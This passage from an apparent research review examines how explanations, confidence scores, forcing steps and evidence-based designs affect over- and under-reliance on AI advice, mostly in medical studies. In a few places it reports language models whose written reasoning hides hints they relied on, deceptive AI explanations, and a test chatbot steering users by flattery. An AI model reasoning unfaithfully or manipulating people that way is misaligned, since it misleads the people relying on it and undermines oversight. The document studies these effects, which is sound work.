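A bad explanation can also lead people to reject correct advice. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", after the halo effect, the tendency to let one quality of a person or thing influence how we judge its other qualities. They tested it on 22 master's students of artificial intelligence, who each solved 19 logic puzzles with what looked like ChatGPT but was a set of prepared answers.

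| Puzzles | Advice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | right | correct |
| 6 | right | misleading |
| 6 | wrong | misleading |

Nine of the right answers came at the beginning, to build trust. The misleading explanations for right answers supported the answer with an irrelevant reason. In one puzzle, the AI correctly said that "flowers" was the odd word out, but explained that the other words were colours. The real reason was that the other words were all names of flowers.

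The students were less accurate when right advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a correct one (p < 0.001), even though they could all have got these puzzles right by copying the AI. If one score were picked at random from each condition, the score with correct explanations would be higher about 79% of the time.

The harm was greater among weaker performers (p = 0.04). Cabitza and colleagues compared the least accurate quarter of students with the most accurate quarter, about five or six people in each group. This comparison is partly circular, because being misled by the explanations several times would lower a student's accuracy and make them more likely to be in the bottom group. The researchers note, however, that Morrison and colleagues found a similar difference between non-experts and experts.

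The students' confidence did not change significantly (p = 0.086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students hadn't noticed anything wrong. But with only 22 students, the study could easily have missed a real drop in confidence.

The accuracy comparison has another weakness, because the correct and misleading explanations came with different puzzles. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so the true effect may be larger than it appears. But with only six or seven puzzles on each side, one or two confusing ones could make a big difference. Giving every student the same puzzles, with a correct explanation for half of the students and a misleading one for the rest, would have avoided this problem.

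It is also unclear why the students went wrong. The paper defines the halo effect as becoming wary of the advice, yet it also suggests that the students didn't check the answers because they were satisfied with the explanations. Students who were satisfied with both the explanation and the answer would presumably have copied the AI's answer, which was correct. Some students may have noticed that the explanation was faulty and rejected the answer too, while others may have tried to apply the faulty reasoning and become confused.

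Misleading explanations may affect people even after the task ends. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations attached to correct advice reduced performance during the task and left people with flawed strategies for doing it themselves. A doctor who accepts the right diagnosis for the wrong reason could therefore make a mistake later, when she has no AI to consult.

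### What a confidence score can do

A confidence score doesn't explain an AI's advice, but it can help people decide which advice to check. Bansal and colleagues' AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was least confident. A participant with time to read only half the reviews carefully could have found nearly all of the AI's mistakes by choosing those 25.

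In the earlier model of checking, the radiologist didn't check software that was wrong in 2% of cases, so all its errors got through. Suppose a check still takes one minute and an error still loses her 30 minutes, but the software now marks 10% of X-rays as uncertain, and is wrong on 15.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest.

| X-rays | Loss needed for a check to pay | Does she check? | Errors that get through, as a share of all X-rays |
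|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain (10%) | about 8 minutes | yes | 0.31% |
| Confident (90%) | 250 minutes | no | 0.45% |

Ten minutes of checking per 100 X-rays reduces the total error rate from 2% to 0.76%. The software was confident in more than half of the remaining errors, and the score gives her no reason to look for those.

A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. Of the answers marked 80%, about 80% should be correct. The raw scores in Bansal and colleagues' study did not meet this standard, so the researchers had to adjust them before using them. People also interpret scores differently. Some participants distrusted the AI when its score fell below a cut-off, which was usually between 80% and 100% but sometimes as low as 65%.

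The form of the score matters too. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which 302 clinicians judged photographs of skin lesions with different kinds of AI support. The clinicians became more accurate when they saw the AI's confidence in each relevant diagnosis, but not when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant or a set of similar pictures.

Researchers disagree about what to show when a system's confidence is low. Bansal and colleagues added the case for the other answer. Cabitza and colleagues recommend giving no explanation unless the system is highly confident, to avoid making doubtful advice persuasive. Under that rule, people could still see convincing explanations for wrong advice when the system is highly confident.

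### Reasons written by language models

Large language models make these problems harder. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models tend to write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and that reliable confidence scores are harder to calculate for them than for older predictive systems.

Asking a model to reason before it answers can make its confidence less informative. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In a small experiment, a model reasoned and answered repeatedly with its earlier reasoning and answers still in view. After one round, the probability it gave its answer rose to nearly 100%, although its accuracy did not improve. The effect was milder in ordinary use, where the model tended to be more confident in its final answer when its reasoning mentioned that answer more often, even if the answer was wrong. A hospital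 that asked such a model for both its reasoning and a confidence score might therefore get a less informative score.

The written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer, in which case readers can't recognize and reject a bad reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models trained to reason relied on hints but mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time.

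Readers can still catch some errors in what the model does write. In a 2025 online study of deceptive AI explanations, conducted mainly with Americans, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that noticing logically invalid statements could help people recognise deception, and they recommended teaching logical thinking. But logic alone would not catch a valid argument that starts from a false premise. Willingness to look for errors may also matter. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes towards AI are a better predictor than demographic characteristics of whether they detect its errors, and that favourable attitudes increase over-reliance.

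Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps someone check the AI's answer matters more than whether it describes how the AI reached that answer. If a chatbot sets out a dosage calculation line by line, a nurse can redo the arithmetic and look up the patient's weight, even if the model arrived at the figure in some other way. If it writes only that the dose is "consistent with standard practice", she has to find out what standard practice is, as she would have without the chatbot.

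## Deciding first, waiting, or asking for the advice

A dosage calculation that a nurse could redo in a minute will not prevent a wrong dose if she never looks at it. Cognitive forcing functions are designed to make her look. Most of them change when she sees the advice, or what she has to do before seeing it, without changing the advice itself.

The idea comes from medicine, where research on misdiagnosis suggested that doctors often go wrong through bias, or by combining the evidence badly, even when they have the knowledge they need. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes two remedies. Medical schools can use courses and simulations to teach doctors about common errors of reasoning, in the hope that they remember them later. Alternatively, a hospital can add a step at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or a rule that the doctor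 must explicitly exclude another diagnosis. Pat Croskerry used a similar term, "cognitive forcing strategies", in the title of a 2003 paper on clinical decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did. But not all the medical evidence is favourable. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing anchoring, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues titled "Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning".

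### Three ways of holding back the advice

Buçinca and colleagues adapted forcing functions to AI advice in three designs:

- Some participants answered first. They decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. The aim was to interrupt anchoring, since advice cannot shape an answer that someone has already given. The researchers also expected people to read the explanation to find out why the AI disagreed with them.
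- Some had to wait. They saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The aim was to interrupt immediate acceptance and give people time to form an idea of their own, which they could then compare with the explanation.
- Some had to ask. They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The aim was to interrupt passive acceptance, because someone who requests an explanation may pay more attention to it. This design also guards against reactance, the urge to resist advice one did not ask for, so it addresses under-reliance too.

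### The meal experiment

The researchers chose a task about food because doctors and judges are hard to recruit. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from each, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten. Someone guessing would get both choices right about 1% of the time. In a quarter of the meals, the simulated AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested removing one that was already low in carbohydrate. Participants could catch this mistake by looking at the photograph.

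For comparison, two standard designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A sixth condition had no AI. The results come from 199 online workers, after the researchers excluded 49 people who mostly chose to remove ingredients that were not on the plate. Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two conditions. In the conditions with an AI, its advice was wrong on three of the 12 questions.

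| Average | No AI | Standard designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of what to remove accepted | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong advice accepted on both choices | not applicable | 30% | 26% |

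For the choice of what to remove, forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. Accuracy on meals with wrong advice rose from 8% to 27%, but people without an AI got 49% of the same meals right. Forcing therefore recovered only 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to wrong advice. When both choices counted, the fall in over-reliance was small enough to be due to chance.

Across all the meals, forcing made no clear difference to accuracy, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted an improvement. The likely reason is more under-reliance. The paper does not report accuracy separately for the meals on which the AI was right, but the averages imply a rough figure. People using the standard designs removed the right ingredient in 56% of all meals and in 8% of the quarter with wrong advice, so for the other three quarters the figure must be about 72%:

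(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise say that forcing made people in the experiment rely less on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first works better than waiting or asking for the advice.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the standard ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task harder. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their main evidence is a set of correlations showing that people handled the AI's mistakes best with the systems they trusted and liked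 least. The lower trust may partly result from noticing those mistakes, since someone who sees that the AI has overlooked a pile of rice has good reason to trust it less.

Delayed advice can come too late when there is a deadline, a drawback that a food task without one would not reveal. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on medical emergencies in which participants decided, against a countdown clock, whether patients needed a blood transfusion. Some displays added a recommendation partway through. Participants often answered and moved on before it appeared, missing right recommendations (103 of 306 cases, 34%) about as often as wrong ones (31 of 102, 30%). Several participants who did see a recommendation that contradicted their first decision said that it made them reflect.

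### Who benefits from being made to think

Earlier research had found that people with a high need for cognition look for more information and process it more deeply, while those with a low need more often go by surface cues, such as who is giving the advice. Buçinca and colleagues therefore checked whether forcing helped both groups. They measured need for cognition with four questionnaire items and split participants at the median. The table covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

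| Average, AI wrong | High need for cognition: standard | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: standard | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI's wrong choice of what to remove accepted | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Forcing clearly helped high scorers on all three measures. Low scorers clearly improved only on the first.

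High scorers were already better at the task, getting both choices right in 44% of all meals, compared with 23% for low scorers. A forcing function that helps high scorers more would widen the gap, which Buçinca and colleagues call an intervention-generated inequality. In a hospital, a forcing function could protect patients less when their doctor doesn't enjoy thinking hard, even though that doctor would still have to do the extra step.

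Forcing also lowered trust in the system from 3.89 to 3.56 and liking for it from 3.75 to 3.44 among people with a high need for cognition, while low scorers' ratings did not clearly change. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that low scorers might benefit from stricter steps and still accept them.

The evidence that the two halves of the sample differ is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each half separately, and a clear result in only one does not show a difference between them. The gains on removing the right ingredient were close, at 21 and 17 percentage points.

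A later study points in the same direction, however. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people partial explanations to encourage them to engage more with the problem. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network; in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, though less than full explanations did, and people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. The published summary covers only wrong suggestions, so it is unclear whether people also rejected more right ones.

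### Human-first and AI-first protocols

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation turns an AI-first protocol into a human-first one. In an early study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), cited by Buçinca and colleagues, lay people made better decisions this way.

Cabitza and colleagues expected something similar from doctors, but the two medical studies in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* showed the opposite. (A ram is an AI that gives its opinion first, and a hound is one that follows the doctor.) In one study, 12 radiologists each read half of the 240 knee scans human-first and the other half AI-first. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned 44 cardiology doctors to read all their ECGs either human-first (21 doctors) or AI-first (23 doctors).

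| Accuracy | Advice only: human-first | Advice only: AI-first | With explanation: human-first | With explanation: AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, less experienced | 84% | 81% | 73% | 83% |
| MRI, more experienced | 85% | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 63% | 83% | 67% | 82% |
| ECG, experts | 68% | 82% | 69% | 82% |

Overall, the AI-first protocols were significantly more accurate in both studies (p = 0.033 for MRI and p < 0.001 for ECG), but the MRI result depends heavily on the explanations. Without explanations, the order made no difference to the more experienced radiologists, and the less experienced ones did slightly better when they judged first. The AI-first protocols did better on scans with explanations, where radiologists who had judged first did badly.

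The ECG result is much larger, and copying the AI cannot explain it. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the ECGs, while doctors who saw its diagnosis first scored 82% or 83%. They must have corrected at least 40% of its wrong diagnoses, even if they accepted every right one. A difference in skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two groups, because the gap is so wide and the groups had similar expertise. The AI-first group may still have been better readers to begin with, as their unaided reading was never tested. The researchers could not tell how much of this group's advantage came from less over-reliance and how much from less under-reliance, since its members recorded no first judgments.

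Cabitza and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may defend it when the AI's is different and stop looking when the two match. Or the AI's diagnosis may replace the doctor's own gut reaction, leaving the doctor free to examine that diagnosis critically. Doctors and lay people may also have responded differently to the order because radiologists and cardiologists have worked with computerised aids for decades.

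Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend human-first protocols at the start of a project and at regular intervals afterwards. A hospital that records unaided judgments can see whether the AI improves its doctors' decisions and whether the doctors' own skill is fading. In *Process over Skill*, Cabitza (2026) tested nine protocols for coordinating people and AI in diagnosis and concluded that a well-structured process can matter more than how well each person or system performs alone.

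### Right answers protected, wrong answers entrenched

Recording an answer also anchors the person to it. Once the radiologist has written "no fracture", she may find it easier to resist software that wrongly reports one, but she may also be more likely to dismiss the software when it correctly reports a fracture she missed.

If answering first simply makes her keep more of her initial answers, right or wrong, she will gain only if she is right in most of her disagreements with the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing a language model's output. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first estimate.

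The ECG experts who judged first may have become entrenched in their initial judgments. Advice raised their accuracy only from 66% to 68%, whereas experts who saw it from the start reached 82%. Campagner and colleagues found strong self-anchoring in MRI readings, which fits this interpretation.

Giving your own answer before seeing the AI's ought to help most when the AI is failing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and half saw the AI's answer first. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first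 ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not help. In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw it first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so those who judged first accepted 48% of the wrong advice and the others accepted 35%. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, a gap of this size in one block could be due to chance, but Schlicker and colleagues had predicted a difference in the other direction.

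The unaided accuracy of the people who judged first stayed about the same throughout, but from the second block onwards their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they were giving up right answers they had already recorded. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

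Participants also under-relied on the AI to some extent. In the first block, they scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected some good advice. The forcing step did not compensate for this by reducing over-reliance. The experiment was also unusual because the AI deteriorated very quickly. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, but this may also have confused people.

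*Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies an alternative in which nobody is asked to revise an answer. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. When the AI was right, the second person often sided with it. People who had given a different answer before seeing the same correct advice switched to it less often. The arrangement reduces under-reliance without letting the AI influence anyone's judgment, but it needs a second person for every disagreement. It also doesn't help when the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

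### Forcing steps with language models

Language models complicate the choice between keeping an answer and changing it, because people can combine their own text with the model's. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, gave 34 people eight tasks each, in which they wrote customer-support replies based on a reference document, with suggestions from a language model. Some suggestions contained hallucinations, statements that the document did not support.

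The researchers tested three forcing steps, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First. The steps improved the overall quality of the replies but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some participants who already had a correct answer added the model's text to it even when the two conflicted, so a customer would receive both a right answer and a wrong one. The usual measures of reliance do not fit this case, because the writer has both kept her own right answer and accepted wrong advice. The experiment therefore shows no clear fall in over-reliance to weigh against a rise in under-reliance.

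In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) put the forcing step between the model's plan and its draft. They had 214 people use a language model for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The model listed the steps it would take, then produced a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors.

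People who examined assumptions accepted the flawed drafts least often, and people who considered changes to the plan accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but no group differed significantly from the control. The paper still concludes that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Under-reliance, which here meant rejecting a sound draft, was also lowest in the assumptions group, though no group differences in under-reliance were significant. The study gives no sign that less over-reliance came with more under-reliance, but it does not clearly show that forcing reduced over-reliance.

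The result is harder to interpret because the order of accuracy fully reversed, with the assumptions group last, when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks. People also judged the flawed drafts less accurately than the sound ones in the raw figures, but more accurately in the adjusted analysis. One possible explanation is that the analysis mislabelled accurate answers as inaccurate. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent and do not resolve the contradiction.

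*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested whether warnings are more effective when people have to respond to them in writing. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. A separate program warned some participants about the tactics in advance and others when the chatbot used one. For each type of warning, one group had to write a response and another did not. A control group received no warnings.

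Participants without warnings followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations. Those who were warned at the right moment and did not have to write a response followed 53.7%, the only significant reduction in the experiment. Requiring a written response did not detectably help further. Participants rarely flagged the manipulation even when the warning changed what they chose, so they may have resisted it without thinking much about how it worked.

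Every measured choice followed an attempt at manipulation, so the experiment could not show whether warnings also make people less likely to follow good recommendations. Each group had 30 members, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the written response.

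## Giving evidence, questions or opposing arguments in place of a verdict

A forcing step can delay a verdict or make someone ask for it, but the person still sees the verdict and has to decide whether to believe it. Other designs give no verdict, so the person can't copy one. Software could instead show a radiologist old X-rays that resemble the new one, argue for each of two possible diagnoses, or ask her a question.

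Without the verdict, the radiologist also loses the information it contains. In the worked example, she was right in 70% of cases on her own and 79% with the software's verdict, so a design that gives her only evidence has to raise her accuracy by nine percentage points to do as well.

### The part of the decision that the machine takes over

*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke) uses a framework from automation research that divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an option and acting on it. A machine can do most of one stage and little of another. For example, X-ray software could fetch the patient's earlier scans (gathering), measure a gap in the bone (analysis) or report a fracture (choice).

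Software that makes the choice has usually done the analysis too, so the radiologist can only approve or reject its conclusion. She then tends to look for signs that would justify that conclusion, which Holmberg and colleagues warn can bias her. If the software only measures the gap, she still has to decide what the gap means. Having her answer first doesn't fully solve the problem, because she still has to make sense of the software's separate analysis after committing to her own answer.

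Holmberg and colleagues did not test this conceptual argument. Automating the earlier stages also has risks. The students in the 1999 flight simulation missed many events because their aid had not flagged them, and a radiologist could likewise overlook a break that the software had not measured.

The designs below leave different parts of the decision to the person.

| Design | What the system provides | What the person has to do |
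|---|---|---|
| Partial explanation | A suggestion and part of the reasoning | Work out the rest |
| Similar cases | Past cases with known diagnoses | Decide which ones the new case resembles |
| Past errors | A verdict, a similar case the AI got right and one it got wrong | Decide whether to believe the verdict this time |
| Judicial protocol | An argument for each diagnosis | Choose between them |
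| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each option | Weigh the evidence and choose |
| AI-framed question | A question about the reasoning | Answer it |
| Deliberation | The AI's view of each factor | Discuss disagreements and revise |
| Provocation | A short criticism of the AI's suggestion | Decide whether the criticism matters |
| Abstention | No answer when the AI is uncertain | Decide alone |

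### Leaving out part of an explanation, or adding a comparison

De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, the smallest departure from giving a verdict, on path-finding and text correction. In a shortest-path problem, for example, a system could draw the beginning of its suggested route and leave the person to trace the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance less than full ones did.

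That result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Suppose a suggested route has ten steps, one of them wrong. If the system shows only five, the wrong step will be missing about half the time, and the person will have to find it without help. Leaving out steps makes her work harder but also removes evidence. Partial explanations might do better where a full explanation is persuasive but hard to check, as with the highlighted words in book reviews. Routes and spelling corrections are both fairly easy to check, so these experiments don't settle that.

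A contrastive explanation predicts the answer a person would probably give and explains why the AI chose differently. For instance, if most people would remove the bread from a meal to reduce carbohydrates but the AI chose the rice, the explanation might compare the two. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found in an experiment with 628 people that such explanations improved people's ability to decide independently more than explanations of the AI's choice alone, with no loss of accuracy. However, people still saw the AI's choice and could copy it. The method also depends on a good prediction, because someone who never considered the bread learns little from a comparison with it.

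### Similar cases with known diagnoses

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that gave no verdict. Ten spine specialists and six trainee doctors looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays, making 288 decisions in total. For each X-ray, the doctor first recorded a diagnosis. The system then showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's and one that did not, and the doctor gave a final diagnosis. The researchers call this a "pro-hoc" explanation, from the Latin for "instead of that", because the examples replace the advice.

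| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 222 |
| wrong | right | 11 |
| right | wrong | 5 |
| wrong | wrong | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). That test treats the first and final diagnoses as if they came from different doctors. Comparing the 11 corrections with the 5 new errors gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is still weak evidence of a benefit. The article also calls the improvement significant based on an odds ratio, but the counts give an odds ratio of 1.14 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.71, which includes 1 (no effect).

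The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers. This may be partly because two of the three examples they saw always supported their first answer. A doctor who wrongly reported a fracture would see two broken spines and one intact one.

The change in accuracy also doesn't show which errors the examples prevented. The reported detection rates imply that the doctors raised five fewer false alarms but missed only one fewer fracture. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious because the patient may go untreated, whereas further scans or a physical examination would reveal a false alarm.

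Showing doctors similar X-rays can mislead them too. The closest matches to one hard-to-see fracture were intact spines, and the closest match to one intact spine was a fracture. Choosing which old cases to show is a form of analysis, so the system can influence a diagnosis without stating one. A doctor may find a misleading match harder to dismiss than a wrong verdict, because the old X-ray's diagnosis is correct.

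### The number of decisions needed

Cabitza and colleagues express the benefit as a "number of decisions needed", the number of assisted decisions it takes to avoid one error. It is modelled on the number needed to treat in medicine. If a drug prevents a heart attack in 2% of patients, doctors have to treat 50 people to prevent one. The equivalent for decisions is

Number of decisions needed = 1 ÷ (error rate without support − error rate with support)

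The doctors made 61 errors before seeing the examples and 55 afterwards. That is six fewer errors over 288 decisions, or one fewer per 48 decisions, close to the article's figure of 50. A hospital can use this measure to compare the benefit with the work involved. If looking at the examples takes 30 seconds per decision, avoiding one error takes 24 minutes.

For specialists, however, the article gives a figure of 6, which cannot be right if it means one error avoided for every six decisions. The specialists made 180 decisions, so they would have avoided 30 errors, but all 16 doctors together corrected only 11. The article's percentages, two of which appear to be misprinted, imply the following counts.

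| | Decisions | Errors corrected | New errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 180 | 10 | 2 | 8 fewer errors |
| Residents | 108 | 1 | 3 | 2 more errors |

The specialists therefore avoided about one error in every 22 decisions. The residents made slightly more errors than before, so the number of decisions needed to avoid one error is not meaningful for them.

The figure of 6 comes from a different formula, which uses an effect size, d, instead of counting errors:

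Number of decisions needed = 1 ÷ [2Φ(d ÷ √2) − 1]

In this formula, d is the change in doctors' average accuracy divided by how much accuracy varies from doctor to doctor, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.3, the formula gives 6. The part in square brackets is the chance that a randomly chosen score with support is higher than one without it, minus the chance of the reverse. The formula compares doctors' overall scores, so the result is not a number of X-rays. If all the doctors had almost identical scores, even a tiny improvement would make d large and bring the "number of decisions needed" close to 1.

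The corrected counts still favour the specialists, who corrected ten errors and made two new ones. That difference would be fairly unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.04) if every decision were independent. But decisions by the same doctor are not independent, and the specialists were one of two groups the researchers examined. The specialists also started with lower accuracy than the residents (76% against 83%), so they had more mistakes to correct. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents may have taken the task more seriously, since they spent about 15% longer on it and competed informally with each other.

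No group in the study saw an ordinary AI verdict, so the results can't show whether seeing similar cases leads to fewer errors or less over-reliance than seeing a verdict does.

### Examples of the AI's own errors

*Let Me Think!* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) used similar cases to make doctors question a verdict they had already seen. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 18 spine X-rays. They received the AI's answer with a map of the regions that had influenced it, and then saw two similar X-rays on which the AI had given the same answer, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The researchers hoped that doctors would consider how far to trust the AI on the X-ray they were diagnosing.

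Accuracy fell slightly after the doctors saw these examples, though not by a statistically significant amount. Doctors changed only about 4% of their decisions, more often for the worse than for the better. Some experienced doctors who had been right after seeing the AI's answer then abandoned their correct answer. The less experienced doctors tended to become less confident, while the more experienced ones became slightly more confident.

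The display always showed one success and one failure, whether the AI had been right about 95% of similar X-rays or 55% of them, so doctors couldn't tell from it how often the AI fails. They could only judge whether the new X-ray looked more like the success or the failure, which may be hard. Showing the AI's record on the 20 most similar X-rays would better help them decide when to doubt it.

### Arguments for both diagnoses

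Researchers call a system that gives a single answer "oracular". A judicial protocol instead presents an argument for each possible diagnosis and leaves the doctor to decide between them, as a judge decides between two parties. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, calls these arguments "perorative" explanations, which are meant to persuade and need not be factual.

*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) also describes an exploratory study in which eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists examined 18 difficult spine X-rays. After recording their own diagnosis, they saw two maps of the same image, one highlighting regions that suggested a fracture and the other highlighting regions that suggested there was none. They could then change their answer.

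The main result was that accuracy with the maps was non-inferior to accuracy without them (p < 0.001). This is evidence that any drop in accuracy was smaller than a margin the researchers were prepared to accept, but Fregosi does not give the margin, so readers can't tell how large a drop the result rules out. Experienced clinicians improved, at least on complex cases, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.045) and comes from one of several subgroups. Less experienced clinicians showed no significant gain in accuracy, perhaps because interpreting two opposing maps was too demanding.

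Like the similar-case study, this one compared the doctors' aided readings with their own unaided readings. A later experiment is meant to compare the judicial version directly with a single recommendation. Fregosi predicted that the single recommendation would produce more accurate diagnoses, because it is less ambiguous and takes less effort to use, but she expected the judicial version to give people a stronger sense that the decision was their own.

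Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, described that experiment while it was still in progress. Medical students and clinicians diagnose ten written cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each of the first five, they receive a single recommendation. For each of the other five, one group receives two opposing diagnoses from the same system, and the other receives them from what appear to be two systems. Fregosi expects this difference to matter because two systems that disagree may resemble two experts, while one system that contradicts itself may look unreliable.

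Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that all participants see the single recommendations first, so practice could make the judicial version look better than it is. Tiredness could have the opposite effect. Reversing the order for half the participants would help separate these effects from the effect of the design.

Equally persuasive arguments can also hide how confident the software is. Suppose it estimates a 95% probability of a fracture. If it presents strong arguments for and against a fracture, the doctor cannot tell this X-ray from one where the estimate is 50%. Showing the probabilities would solve that problem, but it would come very close to giving a verdict.

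### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argued that most systems "recommend and defend", meaning that they give an answer and then explain why it is right. He proposed evaluative AI, which instead gives people evidence for and against the options they are considering. A radiologist who suspects a fracture could ask what supports or contradicts that diagnosis, then ask the same about an old injury.

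One way to measure such evidence is by how much more likely a finding is under one hypothesis than under another:

Weight of evidence = log₂ [P(finding if there is a fracture) ÷ P(finding if there is not)]

In an invented example, swelling appears on 60% of X-rays with a fracture and 15% of those without. Swelling is therefore four times as likely with a fracture as without one, so its weight is +2. No break line is visible on 45% of X-rays with a fracture and 90% of those without. The absence of a line is therefore half as likely with a fracture, so its weight is −1. The weights add up to +1, which means odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a fracture if the two findings are independent and a fracture was as likely as not beforehand.

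The example also shows that evidence may differ little from a verdict. Anyone who can add the weights can recover the software's answer, and a busy radiologist may just look for the larger bar on a chart. The design works as intended only if she also considers whether each finding is really there and whether the software has missed something. Holmberg and colleagues point out that the system usually produces the evidence on its own, separately from people's own analysis.

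Le, Miller and colleagues tested a system based on weight of evidence in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation, and relied on the AI less. Under-reliance rose slightly, as one would expect if people miss good advice when the recommendation is withheld. This is better evidence than the spine studies provide, because it compares the design with the recommendations it is meant to replace.

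### Questions, discussion and criticism

A system can also respond to a person's reasoning with a question. Holmberg and colleagues describe the Reflection Machine, a proposed medical system that generates questions from the data and the doctor's analysis. If a doctor attributed a patient's back pain to muscle strain, the question might be how that diagnosis explains the patient's weight loss.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) tested a version of this idea with 204 participants, who judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some received the AI's assessment with an explanation, while others received the relevant information as a question. For example, if the statement claimed that video games cause violence because most violent people play them, the question might be whether the second fact really implies the first. People recognised logically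 flawed statements better with questions than with explanations or no feedback.

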